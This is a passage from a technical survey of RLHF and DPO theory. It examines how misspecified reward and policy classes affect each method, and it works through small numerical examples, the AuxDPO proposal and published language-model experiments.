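If the hidden reward is smaller, ε shrinks in proportion. With k responses, the construction rules out any guarantee much below ε√(d/(4 log k)), which is 10ε here, from a feasible number of trials. Well-chosen trials give a guarantee of 337ε. The two figures differ by a factor of about 4√(log k), and both grow like √d. For well-chosen trials to give a guarantee of 0.2 with 28,000 features, the linear function would have to be accurate to within 0.0006.

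The construction comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019). They prove that in problems with H successive decisions, a learner may need exponentially many attempts in H once the approximation error is of order √(H/d). This holds even if the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state and only the reward is unknown, as with language models, where adding a token to a text has a known and certain effect. Du and colleagues also prove exponential lower bounds for problems where a linear function of the features predicts the optimal policy perfectly, with a margin, so policy realizability alone doesn't keep the number of attempts manageable.

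Du and colleagues credit Van Roy and Dong, and Lattimore and Szepesvári, with the extension to bandits and with upper bounds that match in ε and d. In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) compare the hard case to finding a needle in a haystack and note that its features are uninformative even though they can approximate the rewards accurately. A learner with a sufficiently accurate linear model can find the good response efficiently. In the multi-step case, *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves that on some approximately linear problems, every algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to √d.

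These results concern unregularized reward, and a KL penalty can make the hidden response irrelevant. If π_ref assigns equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰ responses and β = 0.1, even π* produces the hidden response only about twice in 10²⁶ samples, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing in J.

### Exploration with a KL penalty

No density ratio appears in the bound of Hong and colleagues for a learner that collects its own data under a KL penalty. The reason is that the bonus their learner adds to its estimated reward is large enough to keep the inflated reward at or above r* on every response. The bonus includes ε itself, which is why a single function in the class must be within ε of r* everywhere. Because the inflated reward never falls below the true one, the regularized gap of the policy π it produces is at most

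(1/β) E_π[ (inflated reward − r*)² ].

The average is over the responses of π, the policy that collects the next data. A large error under π therefore shows up in that data, and the bonus shrinks.

In their bound on the total gap, the estimation term d log(NT/δ)/β grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, while the misspecification term Tε²/β grows linearly. Here d is again the complexity of the reward class, not the number of features. With d = 100, log(NT/δ) = 30 and ε = 0.05, the misspecification term exceeds the estimation term after 1.2 million rounds.

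However, the published misspecification term seems too small. The proof concerns how far two reward functions can disagree on a new response when their squared disagreements on past rounds add up to at most some λ. λ must be at least of order Tε², because even the best function in the class may be wrong by ε in every round. The squared disagreements on new responses can sum to about λd over all rounds, but the proof bounds this sum by a multiple of d. Restoring the factor of λ makes the misspecification term dTε²/β, up to logarithms.

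The needle problem shows that the published term cannot hold for every class. Let π_ref be uniform over the 2¹⁰⁰ responses, and set β = 0.0144, so that e^(1/β) equals the number of responses. Then π* gives the hidden response half the time and has a regularized value of 0.01. Any learner that hasn't found the response loses about 0.01 per round, and the search takes on the order of 10²⁹ rounds. With 200 million features, ε is 0.0012 and ε²/β is only 0.0001. More features would lower this figure, but the loss would stay at 0.01. The floor of ε²/(2β) from the previous section is still correct for a learner that has a reward function within ε of r*, but finding such a function may take too many rounds to be practical.

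For problems with H steps, Hong and colleagues require that at each step some function in the class be within ε of the regularized backup of the learner's current estimate. This is weaker than approximate completeness, which would require this for the backup of every function in the class. Their main multi-step theorem assumes that the estimates are optimistic, that the squared bonuses have a bounded sum, and that the bonuses on the sampled path are close to their expected values. They state in a corollary that their algorithm satisfies these conditions, but they bound the sum of bonuses with the same argument as before, so the corollary's misspecification term needs the same correction.

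Hong and colleagues also note that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses have extremely large errors. Their pointwise condition excludes this case.

### On-policy DPO with a class that is too small

Unlike Hong and colleagues' learner, on-policy DPO learns from comparisons. Kim and colleagues remark that their results would gain an additive error term without realizability, but they do not derive the term or give its size. An example shows that this term would sometimes have to be very large.

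In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, and the learner's implicit rewards are linear in length. Each round draws a new batch of pairs from the current policy, large enough to remove estimation error, and fits the policy to that batch alone, as in the algorithm of Kim and colleagues. At β = 1, the slope converges to 0.19 and J is 0.517. This matches the best policy in the class to three decimals and is slightly better than the 0.516 from a single round on data from π_ref.

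At β = 0.1 the rounds do not settle:

| Round | Fitted slope | Most common answer under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | long, 91% |
| 2 | −0.29 | short, 95% |
| 3 | 0.87 | long, over 99.9% |
| 4 | −0.50 | short, 99% |

When the policy mostly gives long answers, nearly all the informative pairs include a long answer, and most compare it with a medium one. People prefer the medium answer, so the fitted line slopes down and the next policy mostly gives short answers. Most of its pairs compare a short answer with a medium one, and people again prefer the medium one, so the line slopes up and the policy returns to long answers. J ends up alternating between about 0.39 and −0.10, both below the reference policy's 0.5 and far below π*'s 0.891. Under realizability this cannot happen with unlimited data, because any batch that covers the relevant responses leads to the same π*. If the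 class is too small, the data from each policy determine which wrong policy comes next. An additive error term could still describe the outcome, but it would have to be about 1, the entire range of the reward.

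## When the policy class is too small: DPO as a projection

On-policy DPO can oscillate because each policy generates the data for the next. Standard DPO trains on one fixed set of comparisons, so it converges, but when Π does not contain π*, the policy it converges to depends on the composition of that set. Gopalan and colleagues show that this policy can have a lower expected reward than π_ref, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

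### The projection

DPO is maximum likelihood with the implicit rewards F_Π as its reward class, so with unlimited data it converges to the pseudo-true model in F_Π. Let n(x, y, y′) be the number of times the developers compare y with y′ on prompt x. The limit is

r̃ = argmin over r in F_Π of Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( P*(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ P_r(y ≻ y′ | x) ),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs. (Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse-KL projection, though most authors call it forward KL when the true distribution comes first.) When F_Π does not contain r*, even up to a shift, every candidate gets some pairs wrong, and the counts decide which errors cost most.

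r* is a point in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. The rewards that a policy with d weights can represent form a surface of at most d dimensions in that space, and DPO picks the point on that surface closest to r* by the weighted measure above.

As mentioned earlier, this surface is nearly flat around π_ref for large β. To first order in the weights θ,

β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ≈ β ∇log π_ref(y|x)ᵀ (θ − θ_ref),

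which is linear in θ. The rewards that DPO tries to fit have a fixed size, so θ − θ_ref shrinks like 1/β as β grows. The neglected term is of order β times the square of that distance, so it also shrinks like 1/β. DPO then amounts to a linear fit of r*, with the gradients of the reference policy's log-probabilities as features.

### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues' example has a single prompt and three responses: a good one with true reward 2, the best one with reward 3 and a poor one with reward 1. The policy has one weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, in that order. Training starts from θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3.

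Up to a common shift, the implicit rewards are w, −w and 0, where w = βθ. These reward vectors lie on a line, so the DPO analysis in this example needs no approximation at any β. But whenever w ≠ 0, the implicit rewards of the good and best responses lie on opposite sides of the poor response's reward, while their true rewards are both higher than the poor response's.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the good and the poor response. People choose the good one 73.1 percent of the time, and DPO matches this figure with w = 1. With the same w, the fitted model predicts that people prefer the good response to the best one 88.1 percent of the time, but they do so 26.9 percent of the time. The table shows the results at β = 10.

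| Policy | θ | Good | Best | Poor | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, limit of good–poor pairs only | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, ten good–poor pairs to one of each other kind | 0.040 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 1.987 | 1.982 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
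| Highest J in the class | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.018 | 2.009 |
| π* | none | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 2.067 | 2.033 |

With good–poor pairs alone, no method could learn the best response's reward, because the data contain nothing about that response. In the row with counts of ten to one to one, the data determine all three rewards, but DPO still moves θ the wrong way. If the other comparisons are split equally between the two pairs that include the best response, DPO raises θ whenever good–poor pairs make up more than 65 percent of the data. This threshold does not depend on β.

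The losses are small here because a strong penalty keeps every policy near the starting policy. At β = 1, training only on good–poor pairs lowers the expected reward to 1.85. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the good response almost every time and has an expected reward of 2.00, although another policy in the same class could reach nearly 3. The earlier bound on the regularized gap still holds. After the best shift, the implicit reward at w = 1 is within ε = 1.5 of r*. At β = 10, the bound ε²/(2β) is therefore 0.113, and the actual gap is 0.098.

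### Why more data does not help

Doubling every count doubles every term in the projection formula, so the minimizer stays the same. The choices contain no noise beyond what the Bradley–Terry model allows. The loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent would find the minimum. Gopalan and colleagues also point out that no policy can give a response more than three times as often as the uniform π_ref does, so poor coverage by π_ref is not the cause either.

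This happens because the policy has only one weight, θ. DPO must raise θ to rank the good response above the poor one, but lower it to rank the best response above either of the others. It resolves this conflict according to how often each pair occurs, which may have nothing to do with how much each error reduces the policy's performance. In the analysis of Han and colleagues, the choice of pairs determines how widely DPO's estimates scatter around the optimal policy's weights, whereas in the three-response example it determines where the estimates are centered.

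Checking a policy against preference data may not reveal that DPO has lowered expected reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes measuring contextual preference accuracy, which is how often a policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one than it was under the reference policy. If the majority's choice in each pair counts as preferred, DPO's policy scores 10 out of 12 on the data with counts of ten to one to one, although its expected reward has fallen. The policy with the highest J in the class scores 2 out of 12.

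### RLHF is also a projection, with different weights

To see which weights would be right, suppose that the second stage of RLHF has the true reward and searches the same small policy class. For large β, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the expected reward to first order and the KL penalty to second order. The best weights are then

θ ≈ θ_ref + (1/β) G⁻¹ E[ r*(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ], with G = E[ ∇log π_ref(y|x) ∇log π_ref(y|x)ᵀ ],

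where both averages are over responses from π_ref. Reinforcement-learning researchers know this as a natural policy gradient step. In the example, the average of reward times gradient is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and G is 2/3, so θ is −0.5/β, or −0.05 at β = 10. The exact optimum is −0.053.

The formula also gives the least-squares fit of r* by a linear combination of the gradients, with each response weighted by its probability under π_ref. RLHF with the true reward therefore projects r* onto the same flat surface as DPO, but it uses these weights.

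The two projections approximately agree when differences in reward are small and the developers draw both responses independently from π_ref. The KL divergence between true and predicted choices is then about one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference, and the mean of that squared error is twice the variance, under π_ref, of the error in the reward. Minimizing that variance is the same least-squares problem that RLHF solves. In the example, independent draws from a uniform reference produce equal counts, and DPO with equal counts gives w = −0.43, close to RLHF's −0.5. The remaining difference is due to the curvature of the logistic function.

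In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) says that there is in general no way to predict whether DPO will improve a policy. Sampling pairs independently from π_ref is at least a partial exception, and developers can choose to do it. The paper initially assumes that pairs come from π_ref, but then treats the pair counts as fixed numbers. A uniform reference policy would almost never produce counts as uneven as those in its example.

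DPO can lower the expected reward when the data contain equal counts of each pair instead of pairs sampled from π_ref. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, and so gives the good response 87 percent of the time, the best one 2 percent and the poor one 12 percent. Its expected reward is 1.899, and the smallest change to the policy that raises it is to increase θ, which replaces poor responses with good ones. At β = 10, DPO with equal counts lowers θ, and the reward falls to 1.896. With pairs in the proportions that independent draws from π_ref would give, DPO raises θ and the reward rises to 1.902.

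Independent sampling can also fail when rewards differ a lot. One example has a uniform reference over three responses with rewards 11, 1 and 0, and a policy that gives them probabilities proportional to e^(0.65θ), 1 and e^θ. Raising θ slightly from 0 would increase the expected reward, because the response with reward 11 becomes more likely. But DPO with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair lowers θ, because a reward gap of 10 has hardly more effect on the logistic loss than a gap of 5. With a gap of 10, people already choose the better response more than 99.99 percent of the time.

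Many preference datasets are also far from independent draws. Gopalan and colleagues train Llama and Qwen models on UltraFeedback, a public collection whose responses come from other models. In another experiment, they pair the correct answer to each exam question with an incorrect one. In both datasets, the frequencies of the pairs have no particular relation to what the trained model would write.

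### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a change to the loss that makes the counts matter less. It relies on the fact that, when the policy class is small, many reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. To first order, adding δ(x, y) to the reward leaves the best θ unchanged if

E[ δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

The functions that satisfy this equation form the null space of a matrix with one column per response, equal to the response's probability times the gradient of its log-probability. They are changes in reward that small adjustments to θ cannot exploit. In the three-response example they have the form (a, a, c). A small change in θ moves probability between the good and the best response, so adding the same amount to both rewards has no effect. The poor response's probability barely changes, so any amount can be added to its reward.

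Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response an auxiliary variable δ(x, y) and adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. Training adjusts θ and δ together, with δ confined to the null space. The implicit rewards and the null space together span all reward functions, so the sum can equal r* even though the implicit reward alone cannot. In the example the sum must satisfy

w + a = 2, −w + a = 3, c = 1,

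up to a common shift. The solution is a = 2.5 and w = −0.5, which is the value RLHF reaches for large β. It does not depend on the counts, provided that the comparisons link all three responses. If they only include good–poor pairs, any w fits, because c can make up the difference. After training, the developers discard δ and keep the policy π_θ.

With a finite dataset, AuxDPO has 2n auxiliary variables, two per comparison, and a penalty takes the place of the exact constraint. The loss is

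−(1/n) Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ ( δ_w ∇log π_ref(y_w|x) + δ_l ∇log π_ref(y_l|x) ) ‖²,

where r_θ is the implicit reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gopalan and colleagues simulate the three-response example with 50 good–poor comparisons and five of every other kind. Their numbers match β = 1. DPO ends at θ = 0.40 with an expected reward of 1.90, and AuxDPO ends at θ = −0.50 with 2.20. They also test the variants IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a term to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. Both end at θ = 0.10 with an expected reward of 1.97, still below the starting value of 2.

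### Experiments with language models

The main experiments fine-tune all the weights of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The two test sets are MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, and RewardBench v2, which has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. For in-domain tests, Gopalan and colleagues train on 80 percent of a set and test on the rest. For transfer tests, they train on UltraFeedback. A model is correct on a pair if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training.

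| Model | Test set | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench v2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench v2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
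| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench v2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO beats DPO in every case. IPO beats AuxDPO once, on the MMLU-Pro transfer test with the smaller Llama model, where IPO gains 14.58 percent and AuxDPO gains 12.52 percent.

They also had the 8-billion-parameter model generate answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Before training on UltraFeedback, it answered 25.4 percent correctly. Afterward it reached 27.1 percent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO, 32.6 with DPOP and 39.3 with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in five of the ten subjects the paper lists separately, including history, where accuracy fell from 38.1 to 32.6 percent. AuxDPO improved accuracy in all ten.

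These gains are substantial, but they do not show that misspecification caused DPO's weaker performance. Gopalan and colleagues did not run two-stage RLHF, so the results cannot show whether AuxDPO moved the models towards RLHF's solution. An experiment that varies the number of trainable weights tests the theory more directly, because a class with fewer free weights should be more misspecified. They report that AuxDPO does significantly better than DPO when training adjusts only the last block of the network, or a small add-on to it, as the theory predicts. However, the paper also finds that AuxDPO's advantage is larger on transfer tests than in-domain, and a method that merely prevents overfitting could also produce gains on transfer tests.

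The implementation also differs from the theorem in the size of the null space. The null space is large when there are more possible responses than weights, which holds for the set of all possible text but not for a dataset. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, so AuxDPO has at most 680,000 auxiliary variables, while the larger Llama model has 8 billion weights. If the gradients of the responses in the data are linearly independent, the only δ that satisfies the constraint on those responses is zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. If the constraint is instead very loose, δ can fit every preference by itself, and the data no longer determine θ.

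For large models, Gopalan and colleagues avoid the zero solution by penalizing violations of the constraint batch by batch and adding a small reward for nonzero δ. The result then depends on the relative weights of the penalty and the reward, which the theorem does not cover. The method also needs more memory than DPO, about 82 gigabytes on most of their processors compared with 29.

Another objection is that large models may not be misspecified. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, remark without proof that networks with more weights than they need should have a small approximation error. But they measure this error only on the comparisons in the dataset. A model with 8 billion weights may fit those almost perfectly and still be unable to represent r* on the responses it later generates.

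### How far the argument reaches

By AuxDPO's theorem, its θ is within a small error of RLHF's for large enough β. As a bound on the weights, this is weak, because the AuxDPO, RLHF and DPO solutions all approach θ_ref as β grows. Comparing values of βθ is more useful. In the three-response example, AuxDPO gives βθ = −0.5 for every β. The policy with the highest J in the class has βθ = −0.53 at β = 10, but about −1 at β = 1. At β = 1, AuxDPO therefore moves θ only about half as far as it should, and reaches J = 2.121 when 2.154 was possible.

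At smaller β the approximation can produce a worse policy. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, AuxDPO gives a slope of 0.25, again for any counts. At β = 0.1 that policy has J = 0.455, slightly less than the 0.461 of the policy that maximum likelihood finds from equal counts. AuxDPO removes the dependence on the comparison set, but its target is RLHF's solution for a strong penalty.

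Language models may well be outside the range where the target is accurate. The software library that Gopalan and colleagues extend sets β to 0.1 by default, and their published settings list no other value. The approximation also requires a small divergence from the reference, but Song and colleagues measured a divergence of 69 after DPO. In his talk, Gopalan claims only that the remedy can alleviate "some, if not all" of the problems.

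The contrast with RLHF also depends on giving RLHF the true reward. Given that, exact RLHF cannot lower expected reward below that of π_ref in any policy class that contains π_ref. The penalty is zero at π_ref, so the best J in the class is at least π_ref's expected reward. The learned policy's expected reward is its J plus a nonnegative penalty, so it is at least as high. This guarantee does not hold when the reward model must be learned from the same comparisons. Suppose that in the three-response example the reward model can only output rewards of the form (w, −w, 0). From counts of ten to one to one it learns w = 0.40, and the second stage then chooses θ = w/β, which is DPO's policy. Shi and colleagues likewise find that the two methods perform identically when the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way. In this example, RLHF avoids the failure only if its reward model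 can represent rewards that the policy class cannot.

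## Reward model, policy or both too small: RLHF and DPO compared

RLHF can fail because the reward class F, the policy class Π, or both are too small. DPO uses only Π. Shi and colleagues work out which method produces the better policy, as measured by J, in each combination when comparisons are unlimited. They assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in a pair come from π_ref, and that each method reaches the exact optimum of its own objective.

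### The four combinations

If F contains r* and Π contains π*, both methods return π*. The other three combinations use the earlier example of three responses, in which the features of the third lie halfway between those of the first two. π_ref is again uniform, and here β = 1. A loglinear policy then has one free parameter, x, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1. In the cases where the policy class is too small, Shi and colleagues also restrict x to between −4 and 4. In the cases where the reward class is too small, rewards must be linear in the same features.

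The table gives J for each method. Online DPO draws new pairs during training from a distribution that depends on the current policy, and people label them. On-policy DPO is the simplest version.

| Class that is too small | True rewards | π_ref | DPO | Online DPO | RLHF | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 12, 12, 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 9.93 | 11.59 |
| Reward only | 12, 12, 0 | 8.00 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 8.00 | 11.59 |
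| Both, in the same way | 24, 12, 0 | 12.00 | 15.60 | 20.34 | 15.60 | 22.90 |

When **only the policy class** is too small, RLHF learns r* exactly and then picks the policy in Π with the highest J. DPO also outputs a member of Π, so it can at best match RLHF. In the example, the square of the bad response's probability always equals the product of the other two probabilities, so a policy can make the bad response rare only by favoring one good response over the other. RLHF does this by picking x = 4 or x = −4, which lowers the bad response's probability from 33 percent at x = 0 to 12 percent. DPO stays at x = 0 however large the reward is, because people choose evenly between the two good responses, which pulls x towards zero, and the pairs that include the bad response pull equally hard in both directions at x = 0.

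Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also ends at x = 0 when it uses a sampling scheme called PILAF. When the implicit reward is nearly right, the error in a predicted choice probability is about the error in the reward difference times the slope of σ. PILAF cancels the slope by drawing a pair more often when the slope is small, so the gradient of the DPO loss points approximately in the direction that raises J. But the approximation requires small errors, and here the true reward differences are 12 while the implicit ones never exceed 4.

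Their result shows that online DPO can fail, but whether it does depends on the reward scale. If the good responses have reward R, a small departure from the uniform policy grows under PILAF only if σ(R) − 1/2 is greater than 0.75β. At β = 1 this is impossible, because σ(R) cannot exceed 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the condition holds, since 0.23 is greater than 0.075. Without the limit on x, the policy then moves until it almost always gives one of the good responses, with J = 0.89. RLHF finds the same policy, while standard DPO remains at the uniform one, with J = 0.67.

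**Reward class only.** In the same geometry, RLHF now does worse than DPO. The two good responses fare equally well in the comparisons, so the best linear fit gives them equal rewards. The third response lies halfway between them, so it gets the same reward. With a constant reward, the second stage has nothing to improve, and RLHF returns π_ref. DPO recovers π* because its policy class is unrestricted. In general, DPO recovers π* whenever Π contains it, so RLHF can at best match DPO.

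**Both classes.** The methods tie if F and F_Π contain the same functions, because RLHF's reward model is then DPO's implicit reward. Online DPO does better in the example because it draws its pairs from the current policy, so its data change during training. Any x above 0 ranks the middle response below the worst one, and people nearly always disagree with that ranking. In data from π_ref, a third of the pairs with two different responses compare these two, and those pairs stop x at about 1.5. Under on-policy sampling, such pairs become rarer as x rises, and at x = 4 they make up only 1.6 percent. x therefore rises to 4, which gives the highest J in the class. Online DPO does not always do this well. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, on-policy DPO at β = 0.1 swung between two policies that were both worse than π_ref.

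If both classes are too small but one contains the other, either method can win. In one example, the true rewards of three responses are 1, 1 and 0, β = 0.1, and F contains a single function that assigns them 0.1, −0.1 and 0. RLHF has to use this function and ends at x = 2 with J = 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. It wins by luck, because the wrong reward pushes the policy away from the uniform one. Some other wins are tiny. In one construction where F is the larger class, RLHF loses because it overestimates the scale of the reward, but by only about 0.000005 in J.

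Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, the better learned reward gives the better policy, which is right only if "better" doesn't mean "more likely given the data". In the lucky example, RLHF's reward function fits people's choices worse than DPO's constant one but still leads to a better policy. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues derive a more suitable measure for the case where Π can represent the optimal policy of every reward in F. To raise J, the learner should reduce the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs from the policy that the reward produces. Maximum likelihood instead averages over the pairs in the dataset and measures errors in choice probabilities.

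### Experiments with restricted models

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about the safety of answers. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward. They then compared RLHF with online DPO, using three random seeds.

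For an adequate reward class, they gave RLHF the true reward. For an inadequate one, they started the reward model from the fine-tuned GPT-2 and trained only its last block and a linear output layer. They trained all the policy's weights for an adequate policy class and froze the first half of its blocks for an inadequate one.

The results went in the predicted direction. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were restricted, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. When neither was restricted, RLHF's advantage grew as the reward was scaled by 0.4, 1 and 4. This agrees with the analysis of PILAF, whose approximation gets worse as rewards grow.

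The experiment does not isolate the effect of realizability. The restricted reward model had to learn from a dataset, while the unrestricted condition used the true reward, so limited data may have hurt the restricted model as much as its small class did. It is also uncertain whether training all the weights put π* inside Π, and whether freezing half the blocks took it out. The experiment does show that handicapping either model can reverse which method wins.

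### A gap that comes from limited data

Even if the reward class and the policy class both contain the truth, DPO may need far more comparisons than RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of d features of the first token, of which only k have nonzero weight, plus one feature of the second token. If the reward is known to be sparse, RLHF can fit it using only k features of the first token. A policy has to choose the first token by its value q*, which also counts the reward that the second token is likely to bring. They design the second token's feature so that this extra value depends on all d features of the first token, and DPO therefore has to learn weights that are not sparse.

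Error here is the mean squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs. The reward learner's error is at most of order (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. In a simpler linear model that scores a whole response at once, the reward and policy have the same optimal weights, and this difference disappears.

The advantage is modest at realistic values of k and d. In the experiment by Yao and others, k is 4.2 to 7.5 percent of d. At d = 4,096, that puts k between about 170 and 310, and k log d between about 1,400 and 2,600. The reward learner would then need fewer comparisons by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constant factors. The advantage becomes large only if the reward is much sparser than in that experiment.

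Several conditions narrow the theorem further:

- The lower bound for DPO holds only if n is at least of order d², which is about 17 million comparisons for d = 4,096.
- Finding the best k features exactly means searching over subsets of features, which is usually infeasible. For a practical alternative, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, the proven error is of order √(k log d/n). Once n exceeds d², this is larger than d/n, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the practical method.
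- Both learners receive the correct weight for the second token, and every response in the data repeats one token twice. The proof does not extend directly to three or more tokens.

The lower bound also assumes that the DPO learner has no information about the dense part of the weights, since it takes the worst case over all weight vectors of bounded length. But the dense part can be computed from the second token's features, which the policy also uses. A learner who computed it could search for weights that differ from it in only k places, and would match the reward learner's rate. This would require calculating the value of the second token explicitly, which RLHF leaves to its second stage.

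Shi and colleagues also state a separation in J. For the learner who searches over subsets, RLHF's gap is at most of order √(dk log d/n), and DPO's is at least of order d²/n. RLHF's upper bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, so it is smaller than DPO's lower bound only while n is below about d³/(k log d).

In a second experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model with a linear output layer and once with DPO. This was done separately for labels of which answer was better and which was safer. With fewer comparisons, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both. This result is consistent with the idea behind the theorem, but it lies outside the range of the lower bound because GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features in its last layer, so d² is about 1.6 million.

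### Does a smaller β rescue DPO?

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to DPO. They assume that some linear reward is within ε of r* on every prompt and response, and they add one term to each of their realizable bounds on the unregularized gap. Without the coverage factors and the difference between the two kinds of gap, the bounds become

RLHF: √(d_R/n) + 2ε

DPO: d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε, c β KL(π_lin‖π*) },

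where π_lin is the loglinear policy with the highest J and c is a constant. RLHF keeps the 2ε however much data it has. For DPO, they suggest letting β shrink like 1/√n. If the divergence stays bounded, the last term then goes to zero, and they conclude that this setting benefits DPO.

The KL identity shows that, up to the constant c, the last term equals J(π*) − J(π_lin), the regularized gap of the best loglinear policy. As β approaches zero, the KL penalty drops out of J, so the term approaches the highest possible expected reward minus the highest expected reward in Π. This limit is zero only if policies in Π can get arbitrarily close to always giving a best response.

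It is easy to construct a class that cannot do this. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0 but identical features, so every loglinear policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Let π_ref also be uniform.

| β | KL(π_lin‖π*) | β KL(π_lin‖π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 4.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 49.3 | 0.49 |

As β shrinks, the divergence grows like 1/(2β), because π* gives the bad response less and less often while π_lin still gives it half the time. β times the divergence therefore tends to 1/2, which is the expected reward lost under the uniform policy. Similarly, in the example with short, medium and long answers, no policy that is loglinear in length can always give the medium answer, and the product tends to 0.42.

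Nika and colleagues state that the divergence must stay bounded, but the same section of their paper assumes that π* is loglinear. Under that assumption, π_lin equals π* and the divergence is zero at every β, so there is no reason to shrink β to remove the term. The comparison reduces to the case where only the reward class is too small, and DPO's advantage comes from its richer class. Shrinking β can also break the loglinear assumption, because the paper limits the length of the policy's weight vector, and a fixed limit excludes π* once β is small enough.

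Without the assumption on π*, the DPO bound can fail even when the divergence is bounded. The earlier example, with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and the third response's features halfway between those of the other two, shows this when the weights have no limit. For small β, the best loglinear policy almost always gives the same good response, while π* splits its probability between the two good ones. The divergence approaches log 2 (about 0.69), so β KL(π_lin‖π*) goes to zero, and at β = 0.01 this term is 0.007. But DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β, and its regularized gap at β = 0.01 is 0.329. The bound fails because it measures how good the best loglinear policy is, while DPO converges to its projection of r*, which can be a different policy.

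In this example, RLHF with linear rewards in the same features also returns the uniform policy, so it ties with DPO. The bounds suggest that RLHF could lose far more than DPO, because the closest linear reward is off by 0.5, which makes 2ε equal to 1. But the 2ε in RLHF's theorem is only an upper limit on how much it loses, and even that limit holds only if maximum likelihood finds a reward function about as accurate as the best linear one, which is not guaranteed.

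### Which class is too small in practice

Published comparisons of language models include wins for both RLHF and DPO. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others in which RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on Llama models, as expected if the policy class is the limiting factor. They also cite the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, where DPO beat an RLHF system whose reward model started from GPT-2 Large. Shi and colleagues consider that reward model relatively weak.

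Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) run a more controlled test in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They first prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if F and F_Π match and optimization is exact. When there is a reference policy, the proof also needs a realizability assumption. They then try to make F and F_Π match in an experiment that trains Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize posts. The reward model and the policy start from the same fine-tuned network and learn from the same human comparisons. The reward model adds only a linear output layer.

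They use the DPO loss for both methods to rule out differences between optimizers. In the two-stage version, the policy generates 25 summaries of each post, the learned reward model ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries form a new training pair. They call this online DPO, but it is a form of RLHF in the sense used here because the new labels come from the learned reward model, not from people.

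If the classes matched and the theorem's idealized conditions held, the methods would perform equally well. Instead, the two-stage version had a higher win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge and three training seeds. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. The difference in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons.

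They tested several explanations:

- **More training steps.** The advantage remained when both methods took the same number of gradient steps.
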